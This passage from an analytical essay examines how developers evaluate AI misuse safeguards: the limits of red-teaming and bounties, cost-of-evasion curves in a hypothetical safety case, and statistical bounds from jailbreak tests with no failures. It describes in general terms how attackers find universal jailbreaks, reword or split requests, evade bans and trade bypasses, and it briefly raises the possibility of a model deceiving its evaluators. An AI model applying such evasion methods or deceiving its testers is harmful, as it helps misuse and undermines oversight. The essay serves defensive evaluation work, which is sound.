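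The claims were different as well. All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke were supposed to resist an attacker who knew everything about the model, whereas developers of commercial models usually claim only that breaking in is hard. The record does, however, undermine the assumption that a low attack success rate measured by a defence's developers will stay low against better attackers. Bounties are an improvement because they pay outsiders to break the defence. But *STACK* (2025), a study of layered safeguards, argues that even Anthropic's 2025 exercise may be a good guide only to attacks of low or medium sophistication, and that such a time-limited exercise "could severely overestimate system security".

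### Different teams, different results

The institute's paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* calls expert and automated red-teaming "the de facto measure of safeguard efficacy". A good measure gives roughly the same result whoever uses it, and there are reasons to doubt that red-teaming does. According to Bengio and colleagues, the outcome can change significantly with who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the model's access to tools. They add that teams with limited access or resources often miss flaws, so a team that identifies no risk hasn't shown that the risk is low.

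*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, most run by AI companies, and surveyed 104 research papers. It found no agreement on what red-teaming is, who should do it, what resources testers should have or what they should report. In some exercises, members of the public or paid crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two others lasted six or seven months before release.

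In one exercise, time limits led some testers to keep returning to the same subject because harmful answers were easy to get there. Feffer and colleagues point out that subjects which are harder to attack may then go untested. This matters for CBRN claims because a subject will show zero failures whether the safeguards protected it well or nobody attacked it.

Published accounts often don't let a reader tell these apart. Only three of the six exercises released examples of the harmful behaviour they found, and none gave its full cost. All six found problems, yet none led the company to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues conclude that some uses of red-teaming verge on "security theater", a term for measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

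They direct that charge only at people who offer red-teaming as the answer to every possible risk, or who use it to quiet regulators. They also found that in all six cases red-teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, and they describe existing evaluations as "necessary but perhaps insufficient". Their examples, which include GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now old, and Anthropic has since published the hours, queries and payments for several of its bounties.

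The survey has a more basic limit as evidence about reproducibility. It shows that companies call very different exercises red-teaming, but not that repeating the same exercise on the same system would give different results. Bengio and colleagues aren't an independent source on this point, because the research they cite for their doubts about reproducibility is this same survey.

Cases in which different attackers faced the same defences are better evidence. On one set of tests, the automated search that Nasr and colleagues ran succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time. The comparison was uneven because hundreds of people competed against one program, but anyone who had seen only the program's results would have thought that nearly a third of the cases were secure. Similarly, experts found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers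 that bounty participants had missed.

Differences between red teams weaken a clean result more than they weaken a reported jailbreak. Someone else can check a jailbreak by running it again, regardless of who found it or how long it took. A clean result leaves nothing comparable to rerun, so someone who doubts it has to assemble another team and search again. If that team finds a jailbreak, it may simply have been the better team.

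Developers can use this variety by hiring several teams. If teams with different skills and tools all fail, the result is harder to attribute to any one team's blind spots. This only works if the teams attack in different ways. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that running several nearly identical attack programs adds little.

### What is left of the sceptical claim

A clean result can be evidence of robustness, as sceptics' own advice implies. Nasr and colleagues write that no experiment can prove a defence robust, but also that an evaluation "should try as hard as possible to break the defense and ultimately fail". Asking for this makes sense only if failing to break a defence is some evidence that it is robust.

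A weaker version of the claim holds. A clean result is only as strong as the reasons, independent of the result, for thinking that this particular search would have found a weakness. The near-zero attack success rates reported for defences in 2025 looked just like those a strong defence would have produced. A developer who cites a clean result therefore has to show that the search was a good one, and a count of attempts or hours doesn't show that by itself.

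Even a developer who can show this has shown it only for the kinds of attack the testers knew how to make. The people who tested Anthropic's classifiers may have been very good at finding the jailbreaks of the time, but their failed attempts could provide little evidence of how the classifiers would hold up against an automated method the institute had not yet developed.

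## The case for measuring the cost of getting past safeguards

Some researchers would rather measure how long safeguards hold out against a red team than treat the exercise as a contest that the safeguards either win or lose, as developers and sceptics both do. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, so a test of whether a system breaks would give the same result for all of them. But the effort required varied enormously. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert time on one leading model as on another released six months earlier, and the two jailbreaks worked about equally well once found.

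Davies describes what is probably the same improvement as a change from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He also reports that biological misuse took 5 hours to unlock, while other harmful content took 10 minutes, so a single figure for a whole model could be badly misleading. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the monetary cost of breaking frontier models varies by a factor of more than a hundred.

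An attack success rate doesn't show how much effort each success took. As *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, an attack that works on the first query counts as much as one that uses the whole budget. The paper proposes marking down each success according to how many extra steps it took. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) instead measures the time to the first jailbreak within a fixed budget, using survival analysis, the statistical methods medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. These methods suit red-teaming because they can also use data from testers who never succeed. If a tester gives up after 40 hours, the analysis counts that tester as someone who would have needed more than 40 hours to find a bypass.

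When red-teamers find no way past the safeguards, their result is a lower bound on the effort required, at least for the people who took the test. A developer still needs to know whether 40 hours is enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from May 2025, treats this as a search for thresholds, the measured levels of safeguard effectiveness needed for a given level of risk to be acceptable.

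### The Institute's five principles

The UK AI Security Institute had already described the steps of a good evaluation. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, published in February 2025, lists five principles for developers to follow in order.

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve. The AI Security Institute suggests turning a usage policy into a requirement. For example, a rule against using the model for cyber attacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such use. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes. Second, it writes a plan listing the safeguards the deployed system will have. Third, it gathers evidence that they are sufficient, for instance from red-teaming, fixed sets of prompts or automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of this evidence or assess what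 the developer has collected.

The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were good enough at release. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. The Institute would like developers to show that justification to outside reviewers and perhaps publish a redacted version.

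None of this requires anyone to measure the cost of getting past safeguards, and the principles don't specify how much evidence is enough. Requiring safeguards to "prevent" misuse is little help, because no system the Institute has tested would meet that requirement if taken literally. In their example safety case, Clymer and colleagues, three of whom worked at the Institute, instead require a hypothetical developer to show that the expected harm from a particular kind of misuse stays below a threshold.

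They consider a novice attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it.

### From red-team hours to a curve

The safety case starts with a set of harmful requests that specialists in the threat write to cover each stage of the route to harm, in about the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep the set from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the system to it. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer may substitute milder ones, but it must justify the swap, for example by showing that it trains the safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly.

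Testers try to get the protected system to answer these requests. They can reword a request, split it up or combine parts of several replies. A grader then scores what they submit from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each tester's results form a "safeguard evasion cost" curve, which relates the hours spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled. The curve stays near zero for hours and then rises steeply if the tester finds a universal jailbreak, but climbs slowly if every answer takes a lot of work.

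Testers may also take the requests in any order and start with the easiest. A person with a real project needs particular answers at particular times, so the curve should understate the effort it would take them to get past the safeguards.

The developer counts each account ban as extra hours on the curve, based on how long a second red team takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If that takes 10 hours and a tester in the main exercise would have been banned three times, the developer adds 30 hours to the tester's time. Experts adjust the figure for methods that the red team can't legally try. The developer needs to measure the time to open a new account only once for a given set of identity checks, and existing studies may already have measured it.

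Patching can make the test understate the effort a novice would need. The developer in the example retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can use only about three answers a day, so he would get little from a jailbreak before the next patch. A tester with the same jailbreak could get answers to the entire request set in an afternoon. The developer therefore patches the test system after every three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. If jailbreaks are too rare to test the patching, the developer can make several variants of one jailbreak, give them to different testers and see how quickly each stops working.

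The developer then pools the adjusted curves into a single distribution, which gives the range of times that evasion might take for any number of requests. The developer uses a smooth trend to extend this distribution past the hours that the testers worked. The spread is worth keeping because an average can be far from every tester's time. If one tester needed 6 hours and another needed 300, the average would be 153.

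### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why the shape of the curve matters. Suppose a project needs 50 answers and each saves 4 hours of work. Without safeguards, the model saves 200 hours. If a user finds a reusable bypass in 6 hours, he still saves 194. If no reusable bypass exists and getting past the safeguards takes 5 hours per answer, he spends 250 hours to save 200 and would be better off without the model.

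| Illustrative case | Hours spent on evasion | Net hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 200 |
| One reusable bypass, found in 6 hours | 6 | 194 |
| A new 6-hour bypass after every three answers | 102 | 98 |
| 5 hours of evasion for every answer | 250 | None (a loss of 50) |
| Half the answers cost 1 hour and half cost 9, and he asks only for the cheap ones | 25 | 75 |

Finding a reusable bypass would have to take 200 hours to cancel the benefit, but 4 hours per answer is enough if each answer needs its own bypass. Universal jailbreaks therefore matter most, and a developer that blocks them can tolerate some individual answers getting through.

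The third row shows what fast patching could achieve if each replacement bypass takes as long to find as the first. It also assumes that the attacker can't use more than three answers a day. If someone asked all 50 questions on the first day and saved the replies, the second row would apply instead. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgment that novices wouldn't gain from doing this. That may be right if the later questions depend on what went wrong in the earlier steps, but the third row's result depends heavily on that judgment.

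In the last two rows, an answer takes 5 hours on average to get, yet an attacker who uses the model selectively still saves a lot of time. The safety case assumes that novices make the same requests they would have made to an unprotected model, in the same order, and just spend longer on them. A developer who relies on that assumption could conclude that the model saves no time when a selective attacker would save 75 hours.

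### From hours to risk

Saving people time matters only if it changes what they do. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model", which compares the expected harm with the safeguarded model to the expected harm without it.

Experts on the threat first estimate how many attempts take place each year (*a*) and how much damage a successful one does on average (*D*). They also estimate two functions. The "time-cost" curve, *p*(*t*), gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* hours of work. The "willingness to pay" distribution, *f*(*t*), describes how many hours attackers are prepared to invest, since the price here is time. The annual risk is then

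*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the chance that an average attempt succeeds, taking into account that some people give up early and others persist.

The developer works out this risk for a world without the model from the experts' estimate of how people fare with existing tools. The experts also use tests of what the model can do to estimate a second curve, which shows how the chance of success rises with time spent using the unprotected model. The developer shifts that curve to the right by the hours the red team spent on evasion to get the curve for the safeguarded model. For example, if a novice with the unprotected model would have a 1% chance of success by the time he had made 20 requests, then with safeguards he reaches 1% only after the additional time it takes to get 20 requests past them. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk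 with no model.

To continue the invented example, suppose that the project takes 1,000 hours without the model and 800 with it, and that everyone who puts in the hours succeeds. Out of every 100 people who try, 4 would keep going for 1,000 hours and 6 would keep going for 800, so the unprotected model adds two successes. A single 6-hour bypass raises the total to 806 hours, which will deter almost nobody who would have worked for 800, so nearly all of the increase remains. If the bypass instead takes 5 hours for each answer, the project takes 1,050 hours with the model, which is longer than without it, and the two extra successes disappear.

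Needing 6 hours to get past safeguards could deter far more people if the whole project took 10 hours than if it took much longer. Whether a bypass time is high or low therefore depends on how much work the bypass saves and how patient the people who want it are.

### Three policies for deployment

An estimate made before release soon goes out of date, because after release many more people can look for jailbreaks and share what they find. The hypothetical developer therefore commits to three policies.

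The developer tests both the model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before release, and deploys the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working after release, for months at a time if necessary. The testers search the internet for jailbreaks and are given the same budget a novice would have for buying them on the dark web. If the developer predicts from an evaluation that risk will exceed the threshold, it fixes the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model.

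Clymer and colleagues say that the one-month figure is arbitrary and stands in for however long a developer expects to need. To check whether it is short enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Novices in the simulation start at random times and need a long time to finish, so the risk builds gradually. With the example settings, three months pass before it crosses the threshold.

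### What the argument has to assume

The safety case arranges this as a tree, in which narrower claims support broader ones. The top claim is that the model doesn't raise a given class of risk above the threshold. It depends on three others: that the model could exceed the threshold only by helping novices along the route studied, that the safeguards and policies keep the risk from that route below it, and that the safeguards stay in place. Most of the detail concerns the second of these three claims.

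| Premise | What the developer offers in support |
|---|---|
| Only the route studied could push risk over the threshold | Experts' reading of the capability tests |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its stated policies |
| The requests represent what attackers would ask | Expert judgment |
| The safeguards in the test are a cautious stand-in for those in use | A comparison of the two, plus expert judgment about patching |
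| Testers are more competent on average than novices, as well resourced and properly motivated | Hiring, pay and access |
| The model behaves in the test as it does in use | Arguments that sabotage or deliberate deception by the model is implausible here |
| The estimate for bans doesn't overstate their cost | The second red team, plus expert judgment about illegal methods |
| The uplift model doesn't understate current risk | Expert judgment |
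| Risk would stay tolerable for at least a month after a sudden failure | The simulation, plus expert judgment about its assumptions |
| Safeguards will stay in place | The developer's commitments, and the lack of outsiders likely to remove them |

A developer could run an excellent red-team exercise and still have a weak case, because the exercise is directly relevant to only a few of these rows. The tree at least shows this, and a reader who doubts the conclusion can point to the premise that seems wrong. That is hard to do with a statement that nobody found a jailbreak in 3,000 hours.

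The first premise also limits the calculation to untrained individuals, so the case doesn't cover a well-funded group with its own scientists. As models become more useful to experts, a developer will find it harder to argue that it only has to worry about novices.

The sceptics are also partly right. Weak testers take longer to break in, which makes the system look safer. Clymer and colleagues address this by requiring testers who are better than the average novice, but the average attacker's skill hardly matters if the best attacker publishes his method.

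### Guesses, trend lines and shared bypasses

Red-teaming can't supply the estimates about attackers, and experts have very little to base them on. Few people attempt attacks on this scale, and those who do rarely leave a record of how many hours they were prepared to spend. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they write that some of its assumptions are false. They add that a developer could make all the assumptions conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. But they worry that a very cautious evaluation could mean "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. They still think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

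That seems right, partly because some of the guesses matter less than they seem to. The number of attempts and the damage from each success multiply the risk equally in every scenario, so they cancel out when the developer estimates what share of the unprotected model's uplift the safeguards remove. In the invented example, a 6-hour bypass leaves nearly all of the uplift in place whether 5 people a year make an attempt or 500. The developer can defend a claim about that share with fewer guesses than a claim about absolute risk. It would still need to know how attackers' patience varies, and it couldn't tell from the share alone whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

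Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want researchers to measure directly how much a frontier model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, compared with conventional tools. Such studies would give the time-cost curves a firmer basis than guesses. They would be much less useful for estimating how long a real attacker would persist, because the participants wouldn't be attackers.

The calculation also assumes that the model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, which is harder to defend. A chatbot might also increase the number of attempts, by encouraging people who would never otherwise have tried, or the damage, by steering someone towards a more destructive plan, and the calculation holds both fixed.

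Extrapolation is risky for a different reason. A smooth trend works well enough when testers have to work for each answer separately, but a universal jailbreak gives them many answers at once. Five hours into the worked example, the tester who is about to find a reusable bypass has obtained no answers, and a trend fitted to his results would predict that he will keep failing. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation is difficult and recommend continuous testing so that forecasts only need to cover a short period. Their simulation of a sudden collapse is probably the better protection, because it doesn't require anyone to predict when the collapse will come.

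Sharing or selling bypasses could undermine the idea of a cost per attacker, because anyone who gets one second-hand pays only the asking price, if there is one. In the safety case, the developer responds by paying bounties for jailbreaks, and by buying them on black markets when the price falls to what a novice might conceivably pay. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have also backed bounties to deal with bypasses. But bounties attract people who want money or credit, and offer much less to a group that found a jailbreak for its own use and has good reason to keep it secret.

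This makes the one-month window less reassuring. The month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, while the three months in the simulation begin when the jailbreak appears, so the developer has about two months to notice the risk. That should be plenty for a method on a public forum, but a private one could go undetected for longer. The simulation also assumes that releasing a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, and a widely publicised one might well attract more. The three-month figure comes from example settings, so a real developer would have to run the simulation with its own settings.

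Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that taking a month to respond is too slow if a universal jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, or if a handful of answers would be enough to cause it. They leave these threats as an open problem.

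## How many attempts a claim of reliability needs

If a handful of answers would be enough to cause large-scale harm, a developer can't rely on the weeks it might take someone to find a universal jailbreak. It has to show that harmful answers are extremely rare, and the natural evidence is a long run of attempts that produced none. Statisticians worked out decades ago what can be concluded from such a run, mostly for medicine and safety-critical software.

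### The rule of three

Suppose a system gives a harmful answer in a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent. It survives one attempt with probability 1 − *p* and *n* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which a clean result would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The exact solution is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read about a complication rate of zero. That paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30 cases,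 because the approximation is poor for very small samples. With ten cases, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run of this length would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what people knew before the test.

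*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI safety tests. It is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary and not new. AdvBench, a widely used public test set, contains 520 harmful prompts. A model that refused them all would have a failure rate of at most 0.57%, or 1 in 174, at 95% confidence. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 items, which would lower the bound to 0.14%.

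| True failure rate | Clean trials needed to exclude it at 95% confidence | Chance that 520 trials are all clean | Chance that 2,100 trials are all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% |

A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. But a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would pass the largest of these tests about four times out of five.

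Claims of improvement need more data than claims about a single system. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% for an old model to 0.5% for a new one. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

### What the bound allows a persistent attacker

At a failure rate of 0.57%, someone who made 500 independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. This follows from the definition of the bound, which is the rate at which *n* attempts all fail only 5% of the time. If the true rate were at the bound, an attacker who made as many attempts as the red team did would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

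The true rate may be far below the bound, and it could be zero. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a less pessimistic estimate for computers whose failure could kill people, such as those that control aircraft. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and then sees a period without failures, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is about 50%. By the same reasoning, a model that has refused 520 prompts has an almost exactly even chance of refusing the next 520.

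A developer can also start from the number of tries an attacker has. To claim that someone with 1,000 independent tries has at most a 10% chance of success, the developer must show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 9,500, which takes about 28,400 trials without a failure. The red team therefore needs about 28 times as many trials as the attacker has tries to support a 10% limit, and almost 300 times as many to support a 1% limit.

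These figures apply only if the attacker's attempts are as independent as the red team's. An attacker will be less likely to succeed than the figures indicate if they keep rewording the same ineffective idea, and more likely if they learn from each refusal.

### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

A developer can always report an upper bound, even from an uninformative test. Kaur therefore also calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. Multiplying the odds that the system is unsafe before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so a ratio near 1 leaves them almost unchanged.

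The calculation compares a system with an elevated failure rate *p* and an acceptable one whose rate is some fraction *r* of that. For *n* clean trials, the likelihood ratio is

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*))ⁿ

which for small *p* is close to *e* to the power −*np*(1 − *r*). Kaur mostly sets *r* to one half, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction in failures.

A system that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts would pass all 520 prompts in a test 59% of the time, and one that fails on 1 in 2,000 would do so 77% of the time, a ratio of 0.77. If the two failure rates seemed equally likely before the test, a perfect result should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%. At lower failure rates, both systems would nearly always pass every prompt, and the ratio would approach 1.

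| Elevated failure rate | Likelihood ratio of 520 clean trials | A 50% belief that the rate is elevated becomes | Clean trials needed for a ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 7% | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 44% | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 49% | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 49.9% | 921,028 |

The figures in the table depend on what counts as an acceptable system. If the table compared a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with a system that never fails, which few developers claim to have, the ratio for 520 clean trials would be 0.59, and a developer would need about half as many trials to reach any given level of evidence.

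Kaur also asks when one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. A single failure in *n* trials multiplies the odds that the system is the worse one by 1/*r*, because the worse system fails more often, and then by nearly the same factor as a clean result, because the other trials were clean. The two results are equally strong evidence when the worse system's failure rate, *p*, is about ln(1/*r*) / (2*n*(1 − *r*)). For 520 prompts and *r* of one half, that rate is about 1 in 750. At lower rates, a failure is the stronger evidence. When failures are very rare, observing one roughly doubles the odds, while a clean result hardly changes them.

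Kaur argues that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the failure rate is above the crossing rate, and 1.4 times as strong at a rate of 1 in 100. That comparison is less impressive than it sounds because both results favour safety. A system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure is also evidence for the safer system, as the paper acknowledges. A single failure both counts against safety and is outweighed by a clean result only at rates between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

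### How much evidence is enough

The likelihood ratio that a developer needs depends on the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe and on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would be *L* times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing the model is then worthwhile only if the odds that it is unsafe, after the test, are at most 1 to *L*. Those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 1/(*L* × prior odds).

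In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, so it needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. A developer that started out ten times as confident in its model as the regulator would need a ratio of only 0.1, which takes half as many trials. The two could therefore disagree about whether the same test was enough, even if both interpreted it correctly.

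The number of trials needed rises slowly with the stakes. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, if the mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a delay instead of 100 times, the number rises from 9,204 to about 13,800. Making the failure ten times rarer multiplies the number by ten, so rare failures are even harder to test for in this way than severe ones.

Kaur holds the cost ratio fixed while varying the failure rate. For ordinary misuse, though, a model that answers one harmful request in 10,000 would presumably do less damage than one that answers one in 100, so the largest numbers in the table are probably higher than a regulator should demand. They are more appropriate for threats in which a single answer could be disastrous.

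### Why not just run more trials?

Engineers of flight-control software faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA study, Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy at normal speed would wait over a million years on average to see it fail once, so they can't show by testing that it meets the requirement.

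Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but that testers can run quickly, because these take far less time to test. If the same requirement applied to a system that received one input a month, and testers could feed it ten a second, testing would take 16 days. They thought this didn't help much, because the systems they cared about receive inputs constantly.

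A program can write and submit harmful prompts to a language model much faster than would-be attackers do, and 30,000 prompts is not many for a large developer. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that a benchmark could feasibly include. At that size, a result with no failures couldn't even halve the odds that the failure rate is elevated if the rate in question was below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any CBRN category has a rate that low, since nobody has good measurements of the rates. The 100,000 limit is an assumption about budgets, and developers with a lot of computing power might exceed it.

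Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agree that cheaper computing has made very long tests feasible. But they point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the procedure for recognising a failure are trustworthy. If an automated judge misses one harmful answer in ten, running a million prompts won't correct that error. Automated testing also makes it easy to produce many prompts that are far from independent.

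### When a thousand prompts are not a thousand trials

Test writers often produce prompts from templates, changing the subject or wording but keeping the approach. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each additional version adds less information than a prompt with a new approach would.

Survey statisticians correct for correlated results with a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number of trials. For example, 1,000 prompts from 40 templates, with a correlation of 0.1, have a design effect of 3.4 and count as about 294 trials, which raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 1%. If every version of a template always gave the same result, the 1,000 prompts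 would count as only 40 trials, and the bound would be about 7%.

These adjusted bounds are approximate. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound for the actual number of prompts alongside one from a statistical model that includes the clustering. The correlation can't be estimated from a clean result, because every outcome was the same. The developer has to take it from somewhere else, perhaps an earlier version of the system that did fail, and hope that the new version's failures cluster in the same way.

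Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all, and its 2023 model card reports that the model gave a worse answer than a standard refusal on 4 of the prompts. As Kaur points out, the card supports an estimate of the share of prompts that can produce a bad answer (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), but not of the share of answers that are bad, which is what a user would experience. This is because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, and the number could be anywhere from 4 to 20.

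Even if all 1,640 answers had been safe, the developer could not have treated them as 1,640 independent trials of how the model handles new prompts, because they came from only 328 prompts. Repeated answers are still useful, since they can reveal a prompt that only occasionally gets an unsafe answer.

The formula fits human red-teaming least well. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial of a campaign, not 100 trials of a prompt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse this kind of calculation in their own favour by counting such messages separately. A new trial requires a different person, or at least an attempt that uses nothing from the previous one. If 20 experts each send 100 messages and none of the experts succeeds, the upper bound on the chance that a similar expert would succeed is about 14%. Treating the messages as 2,000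 independent trials would give a bound of 0.15% on the chance that a single message succeeds, which the test doesn't support because the messages aren't independent.

The same approach helps interpret the bounty on Anthropic's prototype classifiers, in which all 183 active participants failed to find a universal jailbreak. Counting each person as one trial gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the success rate, or about 1 in 62 similar people. In the public demonstration of February 2025, one of the 339 participants Anthropic counted (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak. If everyone in the earlier bounty had had a 0.3% chance of success, there would still have been a 58% chance that all 183 failed. The two programmes tested different systems and counted participants differently, but the lack of a universal jailbreak in the bounty was too weak as evidence to make the later one surprising.

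A single campaign can nonetheless provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Suppose a team has a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe system and a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or about 0.11. According to Kaur, a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence that a system's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the team would break the acceptable system 85% of the time, the ratio is 0.67, and even five independent failed campaigns provide less evidence than one by the first team.

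A red team is therefore informative only if it succeeds often against unsafe systems and much less often against systems that are safe enough. The percentages here are invented, and estimating real ones would require testing the team on systems whose weaknesses are already known.

Developers can also undermine the count by fixing the model and retesting it on the same prompts. Suppose 3 of 1,000 prompts succeed, the developer retrains the model on those three, and the full set then produces no failures. The rule of three doesn't apply to that zero, because the developer changed the system specifically to pass these prompts. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so the repaired system needs another long run without failures before anyone can be confident in it. For a language model, that run has to use new prompts.

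Adjusting a classifier's threshold after the test has a similar effect. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, do this deliberately with software that estimates shoppers' ages. They set the threshold just high enough to catch every under-age person in the test set, then measure how many adults the software wrongly flags. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold afterwards could make the software look more reliable than if the threshold had been fixed in advance. A developer that tightens its filter until it blocks every jailbreak in a test set could overstate the filter's reliability in the same way.

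### Attackers do not draw at random

Some prompts are much more likely than others to cause a failure, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues call the assumption that all test items are equally likely to do so only a rule of thumb. The bound still holds if the tester draws prompts at random from the population of interest, but it applies to the average failure rate across that population. An attacker will look for the prompts most likely to cause a failure.

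If one prompt in 10,000 always gets the model to comply and the rest never do, a random test of 2,100 prompts would find no failures 81% of the time. The developer would then correctly report an average failure rate of at most 0.14%, but someone who found the working prompt would succeed every time. The average failure rate measures only how often people would succeed if they picked prompts as the tester did.

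More generally, Kaur argues that finding no failures on one distribution of prompts sets no upper bound on the failure rate for another, unless there is some reason to think the two are alike. The failures could all come from prompts that the tester almost never samples but the attacker almost always uses.

How closely the tests resemble real attacks is largely unknown. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from users of various chatbots. Prompts within the harmful sets were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. A difference is expected, because the tests are meant to imitate attackers and most users aren't attacking anything. Kaur concedes that the comparison doesn't show how far the tests are from real attacks, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

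One response is to search for the worst prompt during the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that such a search may find failures so unusual that nobody would encounter them in practice, or may miss the ones that matter because it covers the wrong prompts. Their method instead draws prompts at random and makes better use of those that nearly produced a failure.

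### Extrapolating from near-failures

A prompt that a model refuses once may get a harmful answer on another attempt, because language models choose their words partly at random. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Counting failures can hide large differences in this probability. Two test sets can both produce no harmful answers even though the riskiest prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing one in the first set and a one-in-a-hundred chance in the second.

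The method estimates this probability for every prompt in a small test and converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the values near zero. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a nearly straight line among the highest scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the probability for the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

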